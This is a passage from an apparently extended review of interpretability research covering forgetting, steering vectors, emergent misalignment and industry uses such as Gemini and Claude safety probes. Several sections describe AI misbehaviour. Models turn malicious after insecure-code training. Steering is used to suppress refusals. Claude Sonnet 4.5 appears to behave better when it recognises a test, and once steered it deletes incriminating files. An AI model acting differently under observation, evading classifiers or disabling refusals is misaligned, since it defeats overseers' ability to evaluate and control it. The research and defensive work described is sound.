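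The researchers taught the model 1,000 quiz facts in sequence, updating 500 slots at each step. They measured forgetting with a score for how closely the words of the model's answers matched the correct answers on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, although the model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method. When the model learned from Wikipedia passages instead, the sparse method again matched the others on the new material and caused much less forgetting.

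The comparison used simpler gradient steps for the memory and the usual AdamW optimiser for the other methods, because these suited them best. The difference in optimisers does not explain the whole gap, since sparse training also caused less forgetting when all methods used AdamW. The memory layer alone doesn't explain it either, since forgetting increased when training updated every slot that a batch used, or when it chose slots by how often the batch used them without comparing them with the background sample.

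To see where the model stored a fact, Lin and colleagues looked for slots that it used both in every rewording of the fact and in the question about it. They typically found 100 to 500. For the name of the cat in the television comedy *Rising Damp*, they found 169, and training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer the question. The slots the formula selected were generally used on the same words as these shared slots, often at the edges of names. This supports the idea behind the formula, but the researchers judged the match by eye on a few examples. The method itself needs only usage counts.

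The method also requires a model with a memory layer, which most models lack. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three MLP layers of an existing model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with memory layers. They then trained the new layers on general conversations to repair the damage caused by the replacement. The resulting model forgot less when learning new facts than it did with full fine-tuning, but the researchers did not compare this method with LoRA or replay.

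Goyal and colleagues also tested a second rule, which scores how surprising a slot's use is compared with the background. The score is p·log(p/q), where p is the slot's share of the batch's uses and q is its share of background use. The original rule preserved old knowledge better when the new facts came from one quiz dataset, and the second rule did better with another. They attribute the first result to a conflict between training and a constraint to stay close to the background. But the second rule only ranks slots and does not impose that constraint. Algebraically, it differs from the original rule mainly by giving a higher score per use to slots that the batch uses often.

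This follow-up used a model less than half the size of the one in the first study. Both studies made far fewer successive edits than the half a million that researchers have made to an eight-billion-parameter model by direct weight editing, so it is unknown whether sparse memory would still prevent forgetting at that scale.

### Controlling what training teaches

Training can cause unwanted changes besides forgetting. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user, and some of the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Protecting old weights may not prevent it, because the problem comes from what the model learns from the new data.

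In concept ablation fine-tuning, by Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025), people look for directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept. They can find candidates with SAEs or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and then read texts that activate each one. The method projects the chosen directions out of the activations during fine-tuning, but not when the model is used afterwards. In the insecure-code experiment, it reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without harming performance on the code task. It needed no examples of how the model should answer other questions.

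A second approach adds the unwanted direction during training. In Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues computed difference-of-means vectors for traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to invent facts. They then fine-tuned two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, on data that normally increased these traits. Adding the vector at each training step and removing it afterwards left the models with much less of the trait than fine-tuning without it. Subtracting the vector after ordinary training also reduced the trait, but did more harm to general knowledge.

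A one-weight example shows why adding the direction can help. Let w be how strongly the model produces a trait, starting at 0, and suppose the training data matches a model with strength 1. Ordinary training minimises (w − 1)² and moves w to 1. If steering supplies an amount α, training minimises (w + α − 1)² and moves w to 1 − α. With α = 1, the steered model already fits this aspect of the data, so the gradient is zero and w stays at 0. When the steering is removed, the model doesn't show the trait. With α = 0.6, w ends at 0.4 and the model keeps some of the trait, while with α = 1.5, w ends at −0.5, which may cause other problems.

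Adding a constant vector is the same as changing a bias, so the method amounts to giving the model a temporary bias that absorbs the unwanted change, then deleting it. Ablation instead stops w from reaching the later layers, so w gets no gradient from them and does not change. This avoids the need to choose a strength, but it also removes any useful information those layers normally get from the same direction.

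Both methods depend on having the right direction. If the data can teach the trait through another direction, training may use that one instead. If the direction also carries part of the intended skill, the model may fail to learn that part.

Inoculation prompting, which Daniel Tan and colleagues described in 2025, is a version that requires no access to activations. The training prompts ask for the unwanted behaviour, and the developer leaves this request out when using the model. The explanation is much the same, because the prompt already accounts for the behaviour and the weights have less to learn. It reduced emergent misalignment too. A developer who can name the trait should therefore try a sentence in the training prompts before computing a vector. Concept ablation has a clearer advantage when nobody knows what the data will teach, because inspecting the directions can reveal an unexpected,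 unwanted concept.

### Remedies that need no look inside

Replay, which mixes old training data with new, is the obvious alternative to the other methods for preventing forgetting. In the two-weight example, training on both tasks together leads to w = 1 and u = −2 without anyone measuring which weight matters. Lin and colleagues object that a model must replay more and more data as it learns, and that data from the many training stages of modern models is hard to balance. These concerns are reasonable, but their experiments do not include replay, so they do not show when sparse memory becomes the better choice. Kirkpatrick and colleagues raised a similar objection about storage in 2016. A company that has kept its training data can probably replay some of it, but someone who downloads a model usually has no access to the original data.

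On-policy reinforcement learning often reduces forgetting without any old data. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in its usual style 60% of the time, while a human demonstration uses a style the model would almost never choose. Fine-tuning on the demonstration changes the model's style as well as its success rate, but reinforcement learning can make the usual solution more frequent without changing the style.

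Song Lai and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on seven image-and-text tasks in sequence. Supervised fine-tuning caused severe forgetting, while reinforcement learning did about as well as training on all the tasks together. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, in *RL's Razor* (2025), found that forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task moved from those of the original model. In a small test network, supervised training on answers chosen to minimize this shift caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The source of the training answers therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm. But reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and it cannot easily teach a fact that the model would never produce.

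Interpretability has not yet produced a way to prevent forgetting that clearly replaces these methods. Its contribution to diagnosis is more definite. If an ability has only become inaccessible, a short refresher may restore it, as ten refusals did for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whereas a fact that is gone has to be taught again. A recovery test can distinguish the two cases without any probes or function vectors. The internal measurements explain why the refresher works, and measurements of function vectors also led to a training penalty that protected abilities even when the researchers replayed no data for them.

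## Whether steering failures and side effects can be forecast

A developer who plans to use a steering vector needs to know whether it will work and what else it will change. Benchmarks such as AxBench report averages over many inputs, which can look good even if the vector pushes the model the wrong way on a large share of them.

### One vector, many inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how much the effect of a vector varies between inputs. They used 40 sets of two-option questions, each about one behaviour, such as telling users what they want to hear. For each set, they computed a difference-of-means vector and added it to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they recorded

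m = score of the option that shows the behaviour − score of the other option,

where the scores are the model's values before it converts them into probabilities. The slope of m against the strength is the steerability. A negative slope means that the vector backfires. For several behaviours, the slope was negative on almost half of the questions.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same problem with 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved m in the wrong direction on about a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Such a shift does not always change the answer, since the model still chooses the same option if m falls from 4 to 3.

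Some of the variation comes from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced the training data so that the desired option was equally often A and B, but some vectors still worked much better when it was A, and others when it was B. Suppose a vector raises m by 3 when the desired option is B and lowers m by 1 when the desired option is A. The average effect is a rise of 1, even though the vector backfires on half the questions.

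Writing the training prompts differently does not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues tried seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a pre-filled answer. All seven produced vectors that worked on average, and none was clearly best. The vectors differed in direction even when the training questions were the same, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86.

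### Predicting whether a vector will work

How well steering works depends more on the behaviour than on the model. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the rank correlation between behaviours' steerability in the two models was 0.77, although the models differ in size, design and training data. A behaviour that is hard to steer in one model will therefore probably be hard to steer in another.

Tan and colleagues also changed the system prompt or the user's message. Vectors that had worked well before usually still worked, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because developers often want to steer a model in situations where it does not already behave as they wish.

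The activations used to compute a steering vector give a more direct indication of how well it will work. Each pair of training examples gives one difference between activations, and the vector is the average of these differences. Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the individual differences point in similar directions. For example, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), and so do (1, 2) and (1, −2). Each difference in the first set has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the average, compared with 0.45 in the second, so the same steering vector describes the individual examples well only in the first set.

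Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

‖μ‖² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it),

where μ is the difference between the two average activations. In the earlier example with activations (z + n, n), μ is (2, 0) and the total variance within each group is 2, so the ratio is 4 / (2 + 2) = 1. If the noise had four times the variance, the ratio would be 0.25.

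This ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76 overall (58% of the variation) and at between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. The correlation was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for differences between datasets, so the ratio may also help a developer choose a layer. Part of the correlation may be automatic, because a longer μ raises the ratio and also makes each unit of steering strength a bigger push. However, the agreement between individual differences, which does not depend on μ's length, predicted steerability almost as well.

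Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations with a known true direction for a feature. In these, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely μ matched that direction. This suggests that steering often fails because the examples do not reveal the right direction, though the result depends on there being a single right direction.

A developer can compute these measures before steering a model, and a low value is a good reason to collect better examples or use a prompt instead. But the measures predict the average effect for a behaviour, not the inputs on which steering will go wrong. They also require contrasting examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it a long-term aspiration to predict steerability from only a description of the behaviour.

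### Side effects on safety

A steering vector that changes its target behaviour can also change others. In 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with SAE features related to social bias. Within a moderate range of strengths, they could change how biased the model's answers were with little loss of general ability. Some features also affected kinds of bias that their labels did not cover.

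Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured such effects more broadly. They used five steering methods on three models of two to eight billion parameters to reduce bias, reduce hallucination (invented or unsupported claims), or suppress refusals as a test of how easily someone could disable them. They then checked 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety. Their measure of side effects is

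√(average of (score after steering − score before)²),

taken over the datasets that the vector was not meant to affect. Changes of +0.1, −0.1 and 0 give 0.08. Squaring makes improvements count the same as losses, so this number shows how much changed but not whether the model became worse.

Suppressing refusals was the easiest task. On two of the three models, the best two methods closed more than half the gap between the original score and complete success. All the methods had substantial side effects. Scores for social behaviour, which includes flattery and pretending to be human, fell by up to 76%, and suppressing refusals lowered scores on simple moral questions by up to 26%. Reducing hallucination shifted the models' political answers, by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Side effects measured on one model therefore poorly predict those on another, even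 when the intended change is the same.

By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any vector that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a set amount. This is a sensible check for general damage, but it does not test political opinions or flattery, so a vector that passes can still change either one.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one fixed steering strength is good enough for normal use. Each method's strength was chosen on separate data, then kept fixed in tests of control of the behaviour, general ability, and control under altered prompts. Without steering, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 58% of questions about hallucination correctly. Difference-of-means steering raised this to 84%, but two methods based on principal component analysis lowered it to 28%. On Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 52%, none of the four methods changed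 accuracy by more than four points. All the accuracies are multiples of two points, which suggests only 50 questions per behaviour, so such small differences mean little.

The successful vector worked less well when prompts asked Llama-2-7B-Chat to play a role. Its control score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.67, while the unsteered model scored 0.59 on normal prompts. Ding and colleagues report similar weaknesses with translated and encoded prompts. Their procedure may overstate how much steering harms general ability, because it picks the strength that gives the most control and ignores other abilities. Side effects generally grow with strength, so a developer who accepted a little less control might avoid some of the damage.

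### Misalignment from a steering vector

Steering can also cause emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues saw after fine-tuning models on insecure code. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, computed the average difference between its activations and the original model's, and added this difference to the original model's activations.

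The original model gave almost no harmful answers on two safety benchmarks, but with the vector it gave more in all 16 categories tested. The effect also appeared in other models and with vectors from other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice. Its severity depended on the steering strength, layer and model. Very strong steering reduced the effect because the text became incoherent.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether narrow steering has such broad effects, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the limited settings each study tested. Their own vector came from a model that fine-tuning had already made misaligned. The result shows that adding a constant vector can reproduce much of that change, but not that an ordinary vector for shorter answers or more politeness would do so. Their claim that steering is more dangerous than fine-tuning is also weak, because a lower steering strength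 or longer fine-tuning could have changed the comparison.

### Measuring every side effect

Benchmarks reveal side effects only after someone has steered the model. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested whether a developer can predict them beforehand. To get measurements to compare with the predictions, they listed 67 behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, showing empathy and adding security checks to code, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept the vectors that reliably changed the intended behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 respectively.

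Ong and colleagues applied each vector to 96 prompts at five strengths and sampled four answers each time. A larger language model rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. In the resulting matrix M, the entry Mᵢⱼ is the average slope of the rating for behaviour j against the strength of the vector for behaviour i. To express an effect in rating points, they multiplied the slope by the width of the range of strengths that did not ruin the text. For example, a slope of 2 over a range from −0.05 to 0.05 gives a change of 0.2 points.

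The effect was statistically significant in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded one point. In a small control test, random vectors changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points.

Many of these effects belong to one pattern, which accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Vectors that make the model take more initiative also tend to make it give more examples and explanation, and fewer brief answers. But roughly half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern.

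### Why similar vectors can have different effects

Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a new vector's effect on refusal and its cosine similarity to the refusal vector. Some researchers check this similarity before using a new vector because they expect vectors pointing in similar directions to have similar effects. Across all pairs of steerable behaviours, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in held-out side effects, and its best variant explained 23%.

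One reason is that one vector's effect on a second vector's behaviour often differs from the second's effect on the first's. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where both effects were significant, they had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

A symmetric measure gives the same value for A and B as for B and A. Any forecast that depends only on this value must predict the same effect of A on B as of B on A, so it gets at least one sign wrong whenever the true effects have opposite signs. If the two effects are 0.3 and −0.2, the best single prediction is 0.05, which misses each by 0.25, and more data cannot reduce this error.

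Two steering vectors can have opposite effects on each other's ratings even when their cosine similarity is zero. Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation represents the length of an answer and the second represents hedging. The thoroughness vector is (1, 0), which adds length, and the uncertainty vector is (0, 1), which adds hedging. The judge's rating of thoroughness rises with length and falls with hedging, while its rating of uncertainty rises with both, because longer answers have more room for caveats. The thoroughness vector then raises both ratings, but the uncertainty vector raises the uncertainty rating and lowers the thoroughness rating.

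Asymmetry explains only part of the failure. If the two effects have opposite signs in 26% of pairs, a perfect symmetric measure could still get 87% of all the signs right. Ong and colleagues calculated that the asymmetric part of the matrix holds 35% to 41% of the total squared effect among steerable behaviours. A perfect symmetric measure could therefore capture roughly 60% of that total, far more than cosine similarity does. Most of the shortfall must arise because cosine similarity measures even the symmetric part poorly.

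### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' forecaster treats the vector that causes an effect differently from the behaviour that it affects. It uses between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from the unsteered model, with the judge's ratings of each. For every behaviour j, they train a linear probe pⱼ that predicts the rating from the activation at a later layer. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the activation at that later layer from the one where steering takes place. The forecast for steering with vᵢ is

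pⱼ · Wvᵢ.

W estimates the vector's value four or five layers later, and the probe estimates how this will change the rating. Swapping i and j gives a different number, so the method can predict opposite signs for the two orders.

The table shows how well several methods ranked a vector's side effects when Ong and colleagues withheld that vector's measurements. The numbers are rank correlations for the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. The last row estimates how well a repeat measurement would do.

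| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine similarity, adjusted for covariance | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe alone, without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the side effects of the most similar vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Repeating the measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecaster was better than comparing vectors, but much worse than steering the model and measuring the effects. Copying the measured effects of a similar vector also worked better than the forecaster, although this requires having measured many vectors on the same model. The probes seem to be the weaker part of the forecaster, because when Ong and colleagues replaced Wvᵢ with the actual change in activations during steering, the forecasts clearly improved only on Gemma-3-12B.

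The reported scores also depend slightly on steered runs, because Ong and colleagues used the measured side effects of the other behaviours to choose W's one setting, which controls how strongly the fit shrinks its entries. With a fixed setting, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.33 on the Gemma models and stayed at 0.35 on Qwen. A developer who had never steered the model should expect results closer to these.

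The more useful part of the forecast is the sign of a side effect, meaning whether a behaviour becomes stronger or weaker. Ong and colleagues tested these predictions on the 10% of side effects that the method predicted would be largest. The method got the sign right for 68%, 78% and 71% of them on the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

Cosine similarity, despite its other failures, did almost as well on this test, with 66%, 75% and 67%, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. For predicting signs, the forecaster's main advantage is therefore that it also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector. Its advantage in ranking all of a vector's side effects is better established.

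### What an engineer could promise

Suppose an engineer wants a support chatbot to take more initiative, and the forecast lists ten likely side effects. At 70% accuracy, about three of the ten predicted signs will be wrong, and the engineer cannot tell which. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is below 3%. The engineer could not use this forecast to promise that the chatbot will remain as careful with dangerous requests as before.

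The absence of a warning is even weaker evidence. The 10% of side effects predicted to be largest included only 18% to 23% of those that turned out to be largest. The method predicted the correct sign for at least 90% of the large effects it caught. Checking half of all the predicted effects would find 62% to 69% of the largest ones.

The forecast also ranks effects but does not estimate their size in rating points. Some behaviours are easier to change than others, whatever the vector. A list of the behaviours that had changed most under other vectors identified the largest side effects better than the forecaster did. An engineer who has measurements from other vectors could use them to decide which behaviours to test, and use the forecaster to guess which way each one will change.

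Forecasting saves work when a developer has many vectors to compare. Measuring one vector as Ong and colleagues did takes 96 × 20 = 1,920 answers, about as many as training the forecaster takes, so a developer with a single vector might as well steer the model and look at the results. With dozens of vectors, the trained forecaster can compare them all without generating more text and help rule out poor candidates, leaving a few to test properly.

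All of these figures rely on a language model's ratings. A second judge model agreed closely with the first. But when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the model's ratings, the agreement met the researchers' standard for only four behaviours. The engineer could reasonably promise to test the behaviours most likely to change and to have people check the most important ratings.

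### Forecasts for edits

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was almost no help in predicting whether a model edit would succeed. Predicting side effects is a separate, harder problem, but it could start from the editing formulas, which give the exact change in a layer's output for any key before anyone edits the model. With ROME, this change is the gap r multiplied by a fraction that depends on how similar the key is to the edited one. An engineer could compute this fraction for a thousand unrelated questions, predict that the answers to those with the largest fractions will change, and then make the edit to check.

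An engineer could also try combining the formula with Ong and colleagues' method by multiplying the fraction by pⱼ · Wr. However, their steering adds a vector at every token, while a ROME edit acts mainly at the subject's last token. Attention then has to carry the change to the end of the prompt, and a map between layers at the same token would miss that step. The forecast would also need probes for particular facts, such as which currency visitors to the Space Needle use, rather than for general behaviours such as empathy.

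## Reports from developers, audits and users

Outside research papers, AI companies have used interpretability methods in a public demonstration, safety tests before a release, and filters for user requests. Most reports of these uses come from the companies themselves, and outsiders have checked only a few of the claims.

### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a steered model for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* explains that the company had found an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and increased its activation. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

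Users could see the effect themselves. In the blog post *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) describes asking the model for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

The demonstration clearly showed that the feature affected what the model wrote. Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change", in contrast to a system prompt or fine-tuning, but this is harder to accept because the model brought up the bridge even when it was irrelevant to the question. The demonstration also did not show that steering worked better than a prompt telling the model to keep mentioning the bridge. Anthropic presented it only as a research demonstration, and its *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the experiments behind it as qualitative.

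### Steering a model that recognises a test

Anthropic later used steering to check its own safety tests. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company tested the model in scenarios where it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. The model behaved well but often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained its low deception rates.

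Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a document about the model's abilities and safety tests, describes an attempt to measure the effect. The researchers looked for directions that represented awareness of being tested. Some were SAE features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. Others were differences between activations on two short prompts, one describing the assistant as an AI being tested and the other as an AI talking to a user. The researchers then steered the model away from each direction.

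On 100 invented scenarios, the unsteered model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing each direction made it mention testing less often. The model misbehaved in 0% to 5% of scenarios with most directions suppressed individually, and in 8% or 9% with the most effective ones. Steering with ten random SAE features never produced misbehaviour, which is evidence that the result did not come simply from disturbing the model.

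This control is better for the SAE features than for the directions computed from prompts. The random features had the same length as the chosen ones, but the prompt directions varied in length, so some may have disturbed the model more. The researchers also tuned the steering strengths by hand to get the largest effects without garbling the text. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files without its usual reasoning. Anthropic concedes that the steering may have impaired the model's reasoning in that case rather than revealed how it would behave outside a test.

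The effect also depended on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent (one or a few cases). In scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing some directions made the model more likely to follow harmful instructions.

A separate analysis covered 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model. Among those that did not mention a test, the chosen features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Awareness of a test therefore seems to have influenced the model's ordinary behaviour, but it explained little of the variation between responses.

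Anthropic concludes that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but was still at least about as well behaved as its predecessors. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time on the same scenarios. With only 100 scenarios, the difference between 9% and 11% is too small to mean much, although suppression might have raised Sonnet 4's rate too.

These experiments cannot show how often the model would misbehave in real use. Steering may leave some awareness in place, which would make the measured rate too low, or it may itself cause misbehaviour, which would make the rate too high. But the experiments gave Anthropic a reason not to take a score of zero at face value, and the company called for more realistic tests.

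*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar project in which outside researchers trained models to act differently during evaluations. Researchers know beforehand that recognising a test changes these models' behaviour, so they can check whether steering reveals the difference. This tests the method more directly than experiments on Sonnet 4.5 could.

### Later audits and their limits

Anthropic has continued to use these methods. A later system card has a section on suppressing internal signs of test awareness and another on monitoring features during cases of deception by omission. In its 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. The model also mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, though Anthropic had seen only modest effects on its behaviour.

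Using SAEs in an audit still takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls studying transcripts with them "unwieldy", because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Many of these concern grammar or particular words and are irrelevant to safety. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the researchers compared contrasting prompts to narrow the features down, but this did not fully solve the problem.

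The update describes averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and training an SAE on the averages as a possible improvement. If 50 features are active for each of 500 tokens, an ordinary SAE gives an auditor 25,000 activations to read, while the new kind gives about 50. The researchers tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Claude preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95% using ordinary features, which often contain specific phrases from the text. Anthropic asks readers to treat the update as preliminary, and a language model's preference does not show that auditors would find more problems.

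### Probes that screen requests to Gemini

A more routine use of probes is detecting dangerous requests. A company can have a second language model read every request, but this can nearly double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe is much cheaper because it uses activations the first model has already computed.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They write that their findings informed the use of such probes in the versions of Gemini available to users.

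Their main engineering problem was length. A simple linear probe gives each token a score and averages the scores, so a few suspicious tokens hardly affect the result for a very long text. The probe they selected first passes each activation through a small neural network. It then calculates weighted averages over every window of ten tokens,

(Σ αⱼvⱼ) / (Σ αⱼ),

where vⱼ is a token's score and αⱼ is its learned weight, and uses the highest average. This design worked on long texts after training only on short ones. Training another probe directly on long texts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

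The table gives the error rates, in percent, of this probe, the averaging probe and three Gemini models prompted to classify each request. The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, including several not shown.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short requests | False alarms, ordinary long requests | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Overall error |
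|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 2.21 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 25.5 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 3.71 |
| Averaging probe | 1.1 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 6.18 |

The selected probe performed almost as well as the two stronger language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues write that a variant of it outperforms all the language models, but in their results that variant has an overall error of 2.50%, higher than that of Flash or Pro.

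The weights contain a second discrepancy. The paper states a weight of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary requests, 5 for a missed attack and 2 for a false alarm on harmless security questions, but the published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With a weight of 5, the errors would be 3.1% for Flash, 4.1% for Pro and 4.2% for the selected probe, and the order of the five classifiers would stay the same.

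False alarms on ordinary requests matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are attacks. A classifier that misses 8.6% of attacks and flags 0.7% of other requests would catch about 91 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Blocking every flagged request would therefore mostly affect innocent users.

It works better for the probe to decide the clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a language model. Together, the probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8% of requests. However, the uncertainty ranges were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. All these error rates come from test sets, not from Gemini's users, and Kramár and colleagues caution that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt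 to the defence.

The probes needed labelled examples and careful engineering, but not an explanation of how Gemini represents a cyberattack. An automated search over about 2,500 designs even found one that performed about as well as the researchers' own. The probes therefore show the practical value of reading activations more than that of explaining how a model works.

### Anthropic's classifiers

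Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic intended it to replace the system described in its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which used separate language models to check requests and answers and increased refusals by 0.38%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe on Claude's activations screens every exchange. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. People hired to attack it spent more than 1,700 hours without finding a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

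The new system reportedly costs less than a fortieth as much as an intermediate design in which one language model reads every exchange, and about a twenty-fifth as much as the old system. The old system added 23% to the cost of running the model. The intermediate design was about 50% more expensive, so it added about 35%. A fortieth of that is about 0.9%, which agrees with the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

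Probes account for only part of the improvement. A two-stage system without probes, which also used newer models and more efficient software, already needed 5.4 times less compute than the intermediate design. Adding probes reduced compute by a further factor of eight. Probes don't seem to explain the drop in refusals, because a conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.036% for a system with the same 5.4-fold saving and describes probes as a separate exploration. The rates with and without probes may come from different traffic, so they don't show that probes increased refusals either.

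The share of flagged exchanges is also not an error rate. It puts an upper limit on how many harmless users the system can inconvenience, but it does not measure how many dangerous exchanges the system missed. The attack tests address those misses, although Anthropic organised the tests itself.

### Google DeepMind changes direction

The usefulness of simple probes fits a broader change at Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and developing something more complex only if those fail. It also allows for research driven by curiosity, as long as researchers limit the time they spend on it and then test their findings on a measurable task.

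In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda attributes his team's pivot partly to its work on SAEs in 2024. The team spent the first half of that year trying to improve how well SAEs reconstructed activations, and he doubts that it learned much. It made more progress once it asked what people could do with SAEs. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but linear probes and steering vectors worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team now aims to check after about two weeks whether an exploratory project has produced something true and useful.

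Nanda's account matches the results for known concepts in AxBench and in tests of probes on unfamiliar inputs. The evidence that SAEs help with unknown concepts is weaker, because simpler methods could sometimes find the same problems. Still, his report is more persuasive than most developers' accounts because the team was describing the limits of a method it had invested in heavily.

Nanda's favourite example of useful interpretability is the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. He attributes its success to subtracting the difference in activations between a pair of prompts, and calls the earlier pursuit of near-complete understanding useless for this purpose. Anthropic found at least two directions whose suppression increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. One came from a pair of prompts, but another was the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content, which Nanda's account leaves out.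 The example therefore supports simple methods but doesn't show that SAEs were unnecessary.

### Eight practitioners with a slider

Engineers who don't work for a model's developer may also want to use steering to diagnose the model's mistakes. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers try this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Seven had never used steering before.

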